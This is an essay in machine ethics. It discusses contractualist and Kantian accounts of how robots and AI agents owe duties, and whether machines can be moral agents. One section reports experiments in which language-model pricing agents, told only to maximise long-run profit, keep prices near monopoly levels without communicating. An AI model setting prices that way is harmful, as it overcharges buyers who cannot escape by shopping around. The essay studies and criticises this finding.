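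A woman in a wheelchair could object to a principle that lets robots push through a narrow stretch whenever that is quicker, because they will force her off the kerb into traffic. If robots had to wait, the strongest objection would come from someone whose delivery arrived a few minutes late. The woman's objection is much stronger, so it is wrong to send out robots that push through. It doesn't matter whether the robots have a queuing scheme or whether she has contributed to one. But someone waiting for medicine could reasonably reject a principle that made robots stop whenever a pedestrian came into view. Contractualism therefore requires some cooperation from machines, but not as much as possible.

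A common objection is that the test is redundant. *Contractualist Replies to the Redundancy Objections* (Suikkanen, 2005) defends Scanlon against two versions of this objection. The first is that we must already know what is wrong to know which principles people could reasonably reject. But the woman objects because she might be hit by a car, which is bad for her whether or not anyone has called it wrong. The second is that the danger to her is reason enough not to send out the robots, so the principles add nothing. A contractualist can answer that every robot on a pavement creates some danger, and that we can't tell how much is acceptable until we consider what people would have to give up to reduce it.

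### Agents that keep prices high

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, had language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, set prices in a simulated market. In the basic experiment, two copies of an open-source DeepSeek model each acted for a seller whose product cost $1 to supply. Before each round, each copy received its own prices, sales and profits from up to a hundred past rounds, along with its rival's prices. It then wrote a price, a reason and a plan. Both copies were instructed to maximise long-run profit, with each round's profit counting 5 per cent less than the previous round's. Their only contact was through their prices.

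If each seller did the best it could against the other in a single round, both would charge $1.47. A monopolist who owned both businesses would charge $1.92. The researchers ran the experiment ten times, for up to 1,000 rounds each, and counted prices as settled once they had stayed within 5 per cent of each other for 100 rounds. Prices settled in all ten runs, after 195 rounds on average, at an average of $1.80. When the instructions told both agents to care only about the current round, prices settled at $1.47.

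We can calculate the sellers' gains from the researchers' demand formula. The table gives each seller's profit per round, in dollars per 100 potential customers.

| | B charges $1.80 | B charges $1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| A charges $1.80 | 33, 33 | 15, 34 |
| A charges $1.47 | 34, 15 | 22, 22 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating means overcharging. When both sellers keep their prices at $1.80, together they gain about $21 a round and their customers lose about $29, counting both those who pay more and those who no longer buy. A machine with a plain rule to cooperate would charge $1.80. One that applied Loke's K-question would charge $1.92, the price each seller would most like both to charge.

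The high prices fell to $1.62 when one agent considered only the current round, and to $1.58 when only one had access to its rival's past prices. With five sellers, prices never settled and ended at about $1.51. But they rose to $2.00 with three sellers, and still reached $1.78 when a large model was paired with a smaller one. These results come from simulations with only ten runs each. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) also cites some evidence from real markets, a finding that profit margins at German petrol stations rose after both of two local rivals adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

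In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) investigated why such agents keep their prices up. The agents' instructions also asked for long-run profit and never suggested colluding or avoiding price wars. The researchers went back to various points in completed runs, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and had it choose again. Its price rose by an average of about 5 per cent of the gap between the monopoly price and cost. The agents also tended to answer a rival's price cut with cuts of their own over several rounds. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano and colleagues had earlier reported a similar pattern in simpler learning programs. This pattern resembles the conditional cooperation that protects the owner of a parking vehicle from exploitation, except that here it protects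 a high price.

### Do the customers have a complaint?

Crowe and Jedlickova note in *What's wrong with cartels?* that people often call cartels deceptive or a form of cheating. That charge is hard to make against two agents that never communicate and post their prices openly. If a defector wrongs nobody unless he deceives or coerces them, as White's reading of the formula of humanity suggests, the same seems to be true of these sellers. Contractualism doesn't require deception. Under it, using such agents is wrong if a buyer could reasonably reject a principle that lets firms do so, and the buyer can object that prices will be higher and that shopping around won't help.

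But the buyer's objection may be weaker than the seller's. In the example above, each potential customer loses about 29 cents a round and each seller gains about $10.50. Contractualism compares individuals one at a time, so it doesn't simply add up the customers' losses. Suikkanen's *Contractualism* lists implausible implications for groups of different sizes among the standard criticisms of the theory, and this example seems to fit that criticism.

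A contractualist can reply that we are choosing principles for everyone's behaviour, not just for two sellers. If every seller could do this, a buyer would pay more for food, fuel, rent and nearly everything else, and over a lifetime that is a large loss. The sellers have a weaker objection to a ban, since they would still make a profit at $1.47 and they buy things too. I find this fairly convincing, though it still adds up small losses, within one person's life instead of across many people's.

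It is harder to say exactly what the principle should forbid. It can't forbid sellers to notice each other's prices, because a shopkeeper could reasonably reject a rule that she ignore the prices posted across the street. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, found that prices depend a lot on how a firm sets up its agent. Agents that saw the full record of rivals' prices and posted a new price every round could keep prices high against copies of themselves. Agents that saw only a summary, and revised a spread of possible prices every 25 rounds, moved towards the competitive price. A firm that knows this is responsible for the setup it chooses, even if it never tells its agent to collude. But reasonable people could disagree about how much a firm must find out before it starts using an agent, and about how high a price is too high.

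### Rightful machines

Ava Thomas Wright, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, sees disagreement of this sort as a reason to give machine ethics a different aim. Wright points out in *A Kantian Course Correction for Machine Ethics* that designers must choose among moral theories whose supporters have never settled their disputes. In *Rightful Machines and Dilemmas* (2019), Wright proposes building machines that meet Kant's duties of right, leaving duties of virtue aside. An action is right in this sense if it can coexist with everyone's freedom under a universal law, where freedom means not being subject to another person's choice.

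Duties of right concern only outward conduct, so someone who carries out a contract for fear of a lawsuit has done everything the contract requires. A machine can therefore do what these duties require without a good will.

Wright thinks duties of right also avoid a dilemma about giving machines ethical principles. If a machine can't freely choose its principles, it can only imitate ethical action. If it can, forcing ethical principles on it violates its freedom. Neither problem arises for duties of right, because they require no particular motive and others may enforce them anyway. Building them into a machine might not wrong it, even if it were free.

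Duties of right are also easier to program because they are more precise. It is hard to say how much a delivery robot should do for people in trouble, but much easier to say what it must do under a law like Minnesota's, which requires people at the scene of an accident to help.

### Why the law has to decide

The idea of equal freedom doesn't tell us which robot should go first at the narrow stretch by the station. The first to arrive could go first, or robots leaving the station could give way to robots approaching it, and everyone would be equally free under either rule. Wright (2022), in *Rightful Machines*, stresses Kant's view that even perfectly ethical people would have disputes like this, and that none of them would have the authority to impose an answer on the rest. They need a public authority to do it. (Kant's argument about assurance, by contrast, concerned whether others will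 respect one's rights once everyone knows what they are.)

Once the city has made a rule, a robot that barges through breaks it, even if its owner thinks another rule would be fairer. The rule may differ in the next city, which fits Loke's suggestion that robots could download "cooperation rules" from a platform run by the city where they are working. Without such a rule, a robot still may not knock people over, but its owner has no duty of right to have it warn others of hazards or help a broken-down robot. These would be matters of virtue unless the city required them.

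Laws can also conflict. In *A Deontic Logic for Programming Rightful Machines*, Wright gives the example of a town that requires drivers to stop at stop signs, forbids them to stop in front of military bases, and then puts up a stop sign in front of a base. Wright argues that a machine's logic should expose such conflicts instead of working around them, so that someone can correct the law.

One worry is that the law may settle a question badly. In the 2019 paper, Wright imagines a self-driving car that can't stop in time for five people who are illegally crossing a motorway. It can avoid them only by swerving and killing a motorcyclist. Where manufacturers must pay compensation regardless of fault, Wright expects them to program the car to swerve, because compensation for one death costs less than for five. Where victims who were at fault get nothing, the car will drive on and kill the five.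 Wright regards both legal rules as legitimate, because justice requires a public authority to resolve the conflict by due process.

That is reasonable to say about a law that tells cars what to do, but a legislature that decides who gets compensation has not decided whom a car should hit. In this example the manufacturer decides that, by working out which deaths are cheaper. Wright's view would be easier to accept if it required the law to address the car's conduct directly.

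There may also be no law that settles a conflict between duties of right. In 2019 Wright wrote that one may then, legally speaking, resolve the conflict however one wishes. The 2022 version suggests falling back on the ethical principle of violating as few rights as possible. Neither answer helps much with the pricing agents, because it isn't clear that they violate anyone's rights until a law prohibits what they do. Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" for their agents' behaviour because it has a specific meaning in competition law. If a country's law covers only sellers who make an agreement, agents that keep prices high without one might count as rightful machines there, even though their customers could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it.

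Another difficulty is that philosophers have long disagreed about what gives duties of right their authority, as Martin Brecher and Philipp-Alexander Hirsch describe in their introduction to *Law and Morality in Kant*. Ripstein and others think Kant's philosophy of law doesn't depend on the categorical imperative or on autonomy, the capacity to govern oneself by a law of one's own reason. Their critics think the law can bind us only because we have that capacity. Wright seems closer to the critics, since the 2019 paper ultimately traces the requirements of right to the categorical imperative. If the critics are correct, a robot that gives way as the law requires is conforming to a duty that belongs to the people who built it or sent it out. That duty is enough to guide designers, but it doesn't show that the robot itself owed anyone the right of way.

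## Can a machine be under a duty?

A robot can owe someone the right of way only if it can be under a duty. Most machines can't. A badly made lift may hurt people, but nobody thinks it has breached a duty. The philosopher James Moor distinguished four ways ethics can enter a machine, and Chakraborty and Bhuyan (2023) use his scheme in *Can artificial intelligence be a Kantian moral agent?* to ask which machines might count as moral agents.

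| Moor's term | What makes a machine one | A delivery robot of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical impact agent | Its operation affects people for better or worse | One that forces a pram into the road |
| Implicit ethical agent | Its makers built ethical considerations into its design | One whose motor can't exceed walking pace |
| Explicit ethical agent | It takes ethical considerations into account when it decides, using rules encoded in it | One that weighs a pedestrian's need for room against a customer's need for a parcel |
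| Full ethical agent | It also has consciousness, intentions and free will, as people do | None that we know of |

A robot with Loke's default rule to cooperate would be an implicit ethical agent, and one that worked through the K-question might be an explicit one. Kant holds that only full ethical agents have duties.

### What Kant requires

Kant's moral law applies to every rational being, and he discusses God and angels as well as people. Being made of silicon would not by itself exclude a machine. In *Kantian Moral Agency and the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Manna and Nath (2021) deny that machines can be Kantian moral agents, but they grant that Kant never expressly ruled out non-human agents.

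To be under a duty, a being must have practical reason. Kant says that everything in nature behaves according to laws, but only a rational being can act according to its *idea* of a law. He calls this capacity the will. A stone falls without any idea of gravity, whereas a driver stops at a red light because she knows the rule.

The will must also be free, in both a negative and a positive sense. It is free in the negative sense if natural causes don't determine what it does. Kant counts a person's own desires among these causes, so hunger may tempt someone to steal bread but must not make her do it. The will is free in the positive sense if reason can move it to act by a law that reason itself gives. Kant needs both, because a will with neither natural causes nor its own law to guide it would act at random. Schönecker notes in his chapter of *Kant and Artificial Intelligence* (Kim and Schönecker,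 2022) that a quantum computer is no freer than an ordinary one, since chance doesn't make it free.

Kant's readers disagree about what it means for reason to give itself a law. On a strong reading, reason is the source of the law's content. On a weaker one, which Pauline Kleingeld and Marcus Willaschek defend, nobody makes up the moral law, but each rational being makes it binding on itself. Either way, the being is autonomous. The opposite is heteronomy, in which something else, such as a desire or another person's command, governs the being.

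Finally, a human agent must be able to act from respect for the law, as Kant's shopkeeper would if he charged the child a fair price because it was right. Kant describes respect as a feeling that reason produces in us. Schönecker argues that this feeling both motivates people and makes them aware of their obligations. The borrower can work out by reasoning that his lying promise fails the universal-law test, but he learns through respect that he therefore *must not* make it. On this view, someone without feelings could run the test correctly every time and never recognise that he was bound by the result.

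### Why an angel has no duties

Kant thinks the word "ought" makes sense only for a being that could act against the moral law. God or an angel has what he calls a holy will, which always wants what is good, so "ought" doesn't apply to it. Animals have no duties either, because in Kant's view their impulses determine what they do. People do have duties. Someone who finds a wallet may see that she should return it and still want to keep it, so for her the law is a command.

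Chakraborty and Bhuyan base their case against machines on this conflict. A moral agent, they argue, has to choose the law over her inclinations. An AI system has no inclinations and never faces that choice, so it has neither a will nor autonomy. (The philosopher Thomas Powers had counted the same lack as an advantage, since a machine couldn't suffer from weakness of will.)

If machines have no inclinations, they have no duties. That wouldn't rule out their having a will, because Kant's God has no inclinations either and has a perfectly autonomous will. Schönecker denies that machines have a will on other grounds. An act of will is directed at something, as the wish to return a wallet is directed at the wallet and its owner. He thinks a computer's internal states aren't directed at anything, so a computer that always followed a moral algorithm still wouldn't will anything.

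The claim that machines are free of conflict is also doubtful. In another chapter of the collection, Benossi and Bernecker observe that a self-driving car may have one rule to protect human life and another to keep its passengers comfortable. Conflict could also arise through training. If a delivery robot gains points for arriving early and loses points for crowding pedestrians, it may develop conflicting tendencies, and on a busy morning it may still crowd people.

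The robot's tendencies to give way and to hurry both come from the points, so the conflict between them is like that of a dog that wants to chase a ball and also to stay with its owner. This is a little like temptation, but Kant has in mind a conflict between desires of any kind and a law that would bind us whatever we desired.

Benossi and Bernecker doubt that an agent is responsible for an act only if it could have done otherwise on that occasion. Their doubt rests on a well-known kind of example from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Black wants Jones to kill Smith, and has secretly set up a device that will make Jones do it if he starts to decide against it. Jones kills Smith on his own initiative, and the device never operates. Jones couldn't have avoided killing Smith, yet he seems fully responsible. So a robot might be responsible even if it couldn't have acted differently. But Jones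 is responsible because he acted for reasons of his own, and critics deny that a robot can do that.

### Three arguments from programming

Manna and Nath give three arguments. The first compares an AI system to Kant's shopkeeper. Its programmers command it to act in ways that please its users, so even when it does what duty requires, it doesn't do so from duty. The second is that the categorical imperative becomes a hypothetical one when someone writes it into a program, because the machine follows it only to achieve goals that people have set. The third is that a machine can't go beyond its commands, and so lacks the freedom to choose that Kant requires.

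The first argument shows at most that the machine's conduct has no moral worth. The shopkeeper's honesty has no moral worth either, but he is still under a duty to charge the child a fair price.

The second argument confuses the programmers' purpose with the rule they install. A mother may teach her daughter honesty so that the girl will do well in business, and the daughter may grow up to tell the truth even when it does not benefit her. Programmers could likewise give a robot a rule against knocking people over that makes no exception for the firm's profits. But a rule without exceptions is not necessarily a moral law. A sentry's order never to leave his post has no exceptions, yet its authority comes from the officer who gave it. So the second argument depends on the third, and on whether the machine has a will that could make the rule its own.

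Benossi and Bernecker allow that we can describe a robot as acting on rules, but they think it follows them blindly. They cite Kant's remark in the *Critique of Practical Reason* that without autonomy we would be automata, and that "an alien hand" would direct everything we did even if we felt ourselves to be in charge. They apply the remark to robots, whether engineers write the rules or the robot learns them. They say that even on the weaker reading of autonomy, robots seem unable to make the moral law valid for themselves. The rest of their argument depends on this claim, but they explain what it means more than they give reasons to believe it.

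### Training and upbringing

The image of the alien hand suggests that a machine is heteronomous because other people made it what it is. Fedotova (2023), in *The Problem of the Possibility of an Artificial Moral Agent*, develops this idea from the same passage of Kant. Kant says that if God were the ultimate cause of our actions, we would be like one of Jacques de Vaucanson's eighteenth-century automata, made and wound up by a supreme craftsman. Fedotova concludes that an AI system's "will" is really its developers' will, and that any goals it appears to set are ultimately theirs.

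But parents also make children, and bring them up to have certain principles. Barbara Herman holds that people need moral training before they can use the categorical imperative, since they must first learn to notice that a situation raises a moral question. Fedotova asks whether a will that others have trained in this way could be autonomous, and concludes that Herman's account doesn't quite fit Kant's, in which awareness of the law comes from within. Yet Benossi and Bernecker point out that Kant himself writes that virtue can and must be taught.

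We can reconcile these by distinguishing how a person came to hold a principle from why she holds it now. A pupil first hears from her teacher that there is no largest prime number. Once she understands the proof, she believes it because of the proof, and would still believe it if the teacher changed his mind. A child whose parents taught her to keep promises may similarly come to see for herself what is wrong with breaking them. She would be heteronomous if she kept them only because her parents said so.

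Training by others therefore makes a machine heteronomous only if the machine can't take this further step. Critics will say that it can't, because it lacks practical reason. But that objection depends only on the machine's lack of practical reason, not on its training.

One difference that might matter is that engineers can control the result far more thoroughly than parents can. If a model gives an answer they dislike, they can return to an earlier version and retrain it until it gives the answer they want. If a father could reset his daughter's memory each time she disagreed with him, we would doubt that her eventual agreement was really hers. This is a reason to be suspicious of some ways of training a machine, as it would be for some ways of bringing up a child.

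### Two standpoints

Manna and Nath also argue that AI systems are deterministic and therefore can't have Kantian freedom. But Kant thinks that natural causes determine human actions too. A thief's debts, character and upbringing might completely explain his theft as an event in the world we experience. Kant's solution is to regard the same person from two standpoints. As a part of nature he is determined, but as he is in himself, apart from how he appears to us in space and time, he may be free. So obeying physical laws doesn't by itself distinguish a machine from us, since our brains obey them as well. We need some reason to think that the second standpoint applies to people but not to machines.

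In our own case, Kant's reason for thinking we are free is that we are conscious of the moral law. Someone who realises that she ought to tell the truth, even if she will suffer for it, learns from this that she can. But she can learn this only about herself, because nobody observes another person's freedom or even their thinking. In a passage that Schönecker quotes, Kant says that we can represent other thinking beings only by transferring our own self-consciousness to them.

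We readily regard other people as free because they are so much like us. It is harder to say how much like us a machine would have to be. A language model's statements about itself are poor evidence, because it learns from enormous quantities of human writing and would produce sentences about duty and conscience whether or not it was aware of either. Kant's theory gives no evidence that any machine is free, but it doesn't prove that none could be.

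Schönecker thinks feelings settle the question. He uses Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. When she leaves and sees something red, she learns what seeing red is like. He concludes that feelings are something more than the physical and functional facts. He then says that we can know everything about how a computer works, that there is nothing it is like to be one, and that it therefore can't feel respect for the law.

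The example doesn't support that last step. If a complete physical description of a human brain leaves out what seeing red is like, a complete description of a computer might leave out the same sort of thing. So Mary's case makes it harder to conclude from a machine's wiring that it feels nothing. Schönecker's second reason is that respect comes from reason, which isn't physical. But that applies equally to the human brain, so it returns us to the two standpoints.

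### Rules that nobody wrote

Manna and Nath describe AI systems as following commands that programmers have put into their code, which is true of a lift or a 1980s chess program but doesn't describe a language model very well. Engineers write a training procedure that adjusts billions of numbers in the model, first until it continues human texts accurately and then until it gives the kind of answers its makers prefer. The model can reliably recommend giving way to prams without containing a line of code for that rule, and its makers can't list in advance everything it will say. It is limited by its initial programming only in the rather weak sense that a person is limited by her genes and experience.

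Benossi and Bernecker's point about the alien hand covers learned rules as well as written ones, so it doesn't rely on this mistake. But their claim that robots follow rules blindly is less plausible than it was. A language model can state a rule, consider whether it covers the case, and act on its conclusion. What it writes can also affect what it does. When Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer gave their pricing agents a sentence about avoiding a price war, the agents' prices rose. Acting on a stated rule in this way is at least part of what Kant means by acting on the idea of a law. It isn't all he means, because avoiding a price war is a means to profit and so belongs to a hypothetical imperative.

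Machines now reason well enough to work out what duty requires. The AI systems of 2026 prove major open theorems, so they can presumably see that if everyone made false promises, no one would lend money. But a swindler can see that too, and the dispute is about whether the machine has a will that such a conclusion could bind, which more reasoning power doesn't settle.

### Tonkens's dilemma

Ryan Tonkens argued in 2009 that if engineers did manage to build a machine with a free and rational will, they would violate Kant's ethics by doing so. People who take Kant as their guide in machine ethics, the project of building machines that behave ethically, therefore face a dilemma, because a machine must be free to be a Kantian moral agent, yet they shouldn't build a free machine.

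Tonkens argues that people shouldn't build machines to follow Kant's moral law, for two main reasons. The builders want the machine for human ends, such as nursing or fighting wars, so they treat it merely as a means. They also expect it to live by a law that forbids creating such machines, which is hypocritical. He adds that a machine that applied the law to itself would have to regard its own existence as morally abhorrent.

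If the "ought" applies only to a being that could act wrongly, a real moral agent must be able to act wrongly. This also creates a practical problem for machine ethics, because Tonkens takes its aim to be a robot that never acts wrongly. *What Can A Robot Teach Us about Kantian Ethics?* makes the same point and concludes that we can't morally want robots to be genuine moral agents, only to simulate moral behaviour.

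Jeffrey White's *Autonomous Reboot* replies to Tonkens by drawing on Laszlo Versenyi, who argued in 1974 that a moral agent is an end in itself whatever kind of body it has. Versenyi also thought that we may have a duty to make such agents if we can, because otherwise we would neglect one of our natural gifts. Jeffrey White adds that if a machine's makers built it in good conscience and left it free to follow its own conscience, it would exist as an end in itself and need not find its existence abhorrent.

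The reply seems right about using the machine as a means. Farmers have often had children partly to help on the farm, without treating them *merely* as means. Whether the builders treat the machine merely as a means depends on how they treat it once it exists. This would still limit them severely, since a delivery firm could hardly own such a robot, make forty copies of it and switch them all off when the lease ran out. As Benossi and Bernecker note, robots become less useful to us as they approach personhood, because we may not exploit persons.

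Versenyi's further claim, that we may be obliged to build moral machines, is much less convincing. The duty to develop one's talents is imperfect, so an engineer who could build a moral agent may work on vaccines instead. Benossi and Bernecker think we may even prevent robots from ever becoming moral persons, since a robot has no rational nature for us to disrespect. The robots they describe do lack a rational nature, but this argument would not justify interfering with a robot that had begun to acquire one.

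Fedotova thinks Tonkens has identified the wrong problem with building a Kantian machine. In her view, the attempt would be pointless, since people want artificial moral agents in order to prevent bad behaviour, and a free agent could behave badly. She also objects that Jeffrey White ignores the machine's lack of autonomy. An argument about whether we *may* build such a machine does indeed leave open whether we can.

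### Agents without Kant's freedom

A few philosophers have tried to fit computers into Kant's own theory. In *Coleman's Kantian Computers*, Richard discusses a 1996 attempt that he thinks is partly right, and suggests an alternative. But defenders of artificial moral agents more often require only a less demanding kind of freedom.

Compatibilists hold that people can be free and responsible even if natural causes determine everything they do. *Artificial Moral Agency* (Gudmunsen, 2023) describes two common versions. In the first, a person acts autonomously when she acts on desires that fit her considered values. In the second, she acts autonomously when the process that produces her action responds to reasons. If a robot gives way to a pram, but wouldn't have stopped for an empty box and would have asked the parent to let it pass if it had been carrying insulin, it seems to respond to reasons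 to some extent. It doesn't matter here that its circuits are deterministic.

Kant rejected compatibilism, calling it a "wretched subterfuge" to say that our actions are free merely because their causes lie inside us. A compatibilist can keep Kant's universal-law test but not his account of the will. Those who think that people have duties, but don't believe in Kant's second standpoint, can't cite its absence as the reason machines have none. They need to identify some other difference between people and machines.

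Gudmunsen argues that artificial agents can in principle be moral agents, though none are yet. He holds that a moral agent needs intentions, an adequate response to moral reasons, and autonomy. It need not be conscious, he thinks, because we competently judge which beings are moral agents without first finding out which are conscious. One could object that we simply assume other people are conscious, so he rests his argument on non-human cases, where we can't assume this.

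Gudmunsen compares machines' intentions to those of groups. A company can intend to open a shop in Leeds if its plans and decisions play the right role in what it does, even if it has no mind beyond those of its members. Many machines already have intentions in this sense. Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders require neither intentions nor free will for moral agency. If Gudmunsen is right, Schönecker is wrong to say that a computer's states can't be directed at anything, but a Kantian may still doubt that either companies or machines have wills in the relevant sense.

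Gudmunsen thinks it is hard in practice for a machine to be autonomous and also respond to moral reasons. If its makers supply the moral answers, the machine is only deferring to them, and so isn't responsible for what it does. Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä go further and say robots can't be responsible at all, because other agents gave them their characters. Gudmunsen rejects this as too sweeping. He thinks design destroys autonomy only when the designers' actions are the causal source of what the designed agent does.

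He imagines a scientist who alters one gene in an embryo to make the future child resistant to cancer. The scientist's purpose explains very little of what the child later does, so the child is as autonomous as anybody else. By contrast, a delivery robot's purpose of delivering parcels explains nearly everything it does.

Gudmunsen proposes letting artificial agents evolve, so that impersonal forces shape their conduct rather than anyone's plan. His own example of dogs is a problem for this proposal. He says that dogs are designed, though perhaps only barely, because breeders selected them for purposes that explain most of their behaviour. An engineer who simulates thousands of robots, and in each generation keeps only those that give way to pedestrians, is doing what the breeders did. Training a language model on answers that its makers approve of also looks more like breeding than like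 evolution in the wild.

If nobody selects the agents, they may be autonomous in Gudmunsen's sense, but they will not necessarily cooperate with us. He would welcome this to some extent, because one reason he wants artificial moral agents is that they would have their own values and could show us where human values are biased. A city deciding which robots to allow on its pavements will probably prefer robots that were selected for giving way.

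## If a machine is not a moral agent, can what it does still be wrong?

A robot that has no duties seems unable to do wrong, even if it pushes people into the road. Brian Talbot, Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves accept this in *When Robots Should Do the Wrong Thing*, a chapter of the collection *Robot Ethics 2.0* (2017). They argue that duty-based standards apply only to moral agents, and so not to robots. According to a review of the collection in *The Philosophers' Magazine*, they think an ethics for robots should be consequentialist, judging what robots do by the results alone.

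Suppose a loaded cart is rolling down a ramp towards five people in a loading bay. A robot can stop it only by shoving a bystander into its path, which will kill him. It would be wrong for a person to do this, because they would be using the bystander merely as a means. But if the prohibition on using people this way doesn't apply to the robot, the only consideration left is that one death is better than five, so the robot should shove him.

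In steps, the argument is roughly this:

1. Duty-based standards apply only to moral agents.
2. Robots are not moral agents.
3. So nothing a robot does can breach a duty-based standard.
4. Results can be better or worse, whatever brings them about.
5. So a robot should do whatever has the best results, even where the same act would be wrong for a person.
6. It may still be wrong for people to build such a robot, because people are moral agents.

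Most Kantians accept that robots are not moral agents, and even Gudmunsen thinks that none are yet. Asaro, in *What Should We Want From a Robot Ethic?*, describes a continuum from things with no moral agency to full moral agents, along which robots might gradually move. The argument does seem to cover the robots we have now, but if Asaro is right, it may one day be hard to say whether it covers a particular robot.

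### Binding and measuring

The claim that duty-based standards apply only to moral agents is ambiguous, because "apply" can mean that a standard binds something or merely that we can use it to measure what the thing does. Traffic law doesn't bind a runaway horse, but a witness can truthfully report that the horse went through a red light.

A robot can't breach a duty it doesn't have, but it can do something that would be a breach if a person did it in the same circumstances. This is often what people mean when they say a robot behaved badly. Even if Talbot, Jenkins and Purves are right that robots never breach duties, it doesn't follow that we should stop comparing robots' conduct with what duty requires of people.

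Comparing a robot with an imagined person who behaves the same way is easiest under rules about outward conduct, such as Kant's duties of right. It is harder under the universal-law test, which applies to maxims, because the same movement can express different maxims. A woman who steps in front of a pram may be jumping a queue or stopping the pram from rolling into the road. We therefore have to give the imagined person a purpose, and the obvious choice is the owner's purpose in sending the robot out.

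### Who should do what?

The weakest step is from "no duties apply to the robot" to "the robot should do whatever has the best results". Only an agent can have an obligation, whether to produce the best results or to avoid using people, so a robot that isn't an agent has neither. A consequentialist can say that it would be better if a falling rock missed the path, since this only ranks two outcomes, but it would be odd to say that the rock *ought* to miss. We can still say that it would be better if the robot shoved the bystander, but this also only ranks outcomes, as it would if we said the same of the cart hitting a kerb.

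The designer can act on this ranking, and she is a moral agent with duties. Talbot, Jenkins and Purves accept this. According to The Philosophers' Magazine, they don't think their conclusion about robots makes it permissible for people to create such robots, so it doesn't settle what people should build.

Designing the robot differs somewhat from shoving the man, though. Suppose six people work in the loading bay, and each is equally likely to be the bystander when a cart breaks loose. If the robot shoves, each has a one-in-six chance of dying. If it doesn't, each has a five-in-six chance. All six would choose the robot that shoves, so the designer could say she is lowering everybody's risk, not sacrificing anyone. She would find this harder to say if the five were always employees and the bystander was always a passer-by, because the passers-by would then bear a risk without ever benefiting.

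The designer must also allow for the robot's mistakes. Suppose that one moving cart in ten million is about to kill five people, but the robot wrongly detects such an emergency once in every million carts. For every real emergency in which it saves four lives on balance, the robot will kill ten people by shoving them in front of carts that would have stopped. A designer who cared only about results would therefore build in the prohibition on shoving. Talbot, Jenkins and Purves themselves say that uncertainty can make it permissible, and sometimes obligatory, to build robots that obey a moral view the builder thinks false.

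### Evil without blame

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders count something as an agent if it interacts with its surroundings, can change its state without outside prompting, and can change the rules by which it does so. They count it as a moral agent if it can also cause moral good or evil. They call such an agent accountable, meaning only that it is the source of the good or evil, and they treat responsibility, which brings praise and blame, as separate.

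A delivery robot that learns from experience probably meets these conditions. If it learns that pedestrians jump aside when it speeds up, and one of them falls, it is the source of an evil, whether or not it meant any harm. Floridi and Sanders suggest that people can respond by modifying, disconnecting or deleting such an agent.

A practical advantage of this is that the city can take the robot off the street immediately, without first finding out who was at fault, if anyone was. That may take years, because the robot's behaviour may result from the work of hundreds of engineers and an owner who changed one setting.

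It is less clear that this gives us a duty-based standard. Floridi and Sanders judge an agent by whether its actions stay within a threshold. For a delivery robot, the threshold might be leaving pedestrians a metre of free pavement, so a robot that leaves half a metre has crossed it. But somebody has to set the threshold, and a firm might prefer forty centimetres. The metre has moral authority only if there is a good reason for it. One such reason is that a wheelchair needs about that much room, which matters because of what people owe to wheelchair users.

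Calling the robot accountable is also dangerous. A firm whose robot has hurt somebody might readily agree that the robot was the source of the evil, and delete it to avoid blame.

### The bank's software, the dog and the rock

Sanwoolu (2025) agrees with Talbot, Jenkins and Purves that AI systems are not moral agents and that we can't assess them in terms of duty, praise and blame the way we assess people. Several of her cases show that something can have morally important effects without being a moral agent: a bank's software accidentally overpays someone, a sniffer dog fails to find illegal drugs, and a rock falls and kills a person.

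The software, the dog and the rock have not acted immorally, but we can still judge the software and the dog by what they were meant to do. If the bank's specification requires a payment of £500 and the software pays £5,000, it has performed incorrectly. The dog has no written specification, but it has done badly at the task its handler trained it for. The rock has neither a specification nor a task, so it can't have fallen incorrectly, and we can say only that it would have been better if it had missed.

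A delivery robot is more like the software and the dog than the rock, because it has a job it can do well or badly. But the standard for doing that job well isn't a moral one. Suppose the bank has its software take small fees from customers who are too ill to check their statements. If the software takes the intended amounts from the intended accounts, it is working correctly, even though the bank is robbing its customers. A fault that made it skip a month would leave them better off. Similarly, a robot that shoves people off the pavement may be working as intended.

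Sanwoolu's other cases are about people. A grocer has kept his prices fair for so long that he does it automatically, and we still regard this as moral conduct because he is capable of moral deliberation. A child whose parents forbid lying tells the truth without understanding why. Sanwoolu calls this a morally good action even though the child isn't yet a full moral agent, and compares AI systems to such a child.

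The child is a doubtful parallel. We call her truthfulness good partly because she is learning to be honest, and we praise her to help her learn. A robot that gives way because of its settings isn't developing a virtue. Still, the child's case shows that we are willing to call an action good before the one who does it can take full credit.

Sanwoolu concludes that we should treat AI systems as "morally constrained" instead of morally accountable. Designers could have a system check its plans against Kant's universal-law test, even though the system itself can't have duties. But this doesn't show that they must, and Talbot, Jenkins and Purves could accept everything she says about agency and still prefer a different design. An argument that designers must build in such constraints would have to start from what they owe other people.

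### Ethical, or only correct?

Kant's shopkeeper has a duty to deal fairly and does what it requires, though his honesty has no moral worth. A robot that gives way has no duty to do so, and its conduct conforms only to somebody else's duty. The comparison with the shopkeeper therefore does not justify calling the robot's conduct ethical but without merit.

Calling the robot's conduct "correct" is too weak, because the bank's thieving software was also correct. We want to be able to criticise a robot by a standard that its owner can't rewrite. One such standard is that a machine's conduct is wrong when somebody wrongs another person through it. If a man lets a fierce dog loose and it bites the postwoman, the dog isn't wicked, but the man has wronged her because he owed it to her to keep the dog in. If a boulder rolls onto her from a hillside that nobody could have secured, she has had bad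 luck, but nobody has wronged her.

On this view, whether a robot's conduct was wrong may depend on facts that we can't find by examining the robot. Suppose two identical robots each knock over a cyclist because a sensor failed. One owner had ignored three warnings about the sensor, and the other had installed a new one the week before. Only the careless owner has wronged a cyclist, though films of the two collisions would look the same. Many people would say that both robots behaved badly, and in one sense they did, since a person who rode into a cyclist like that would usually be at fault.

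This also limits when we can call a machine's uncooperative behaviour wrong. If a firm has no duty to share its parking reports, its vehicle does nothing wrong by not sharing them, even if that is unhelpful.

### Designers and owners

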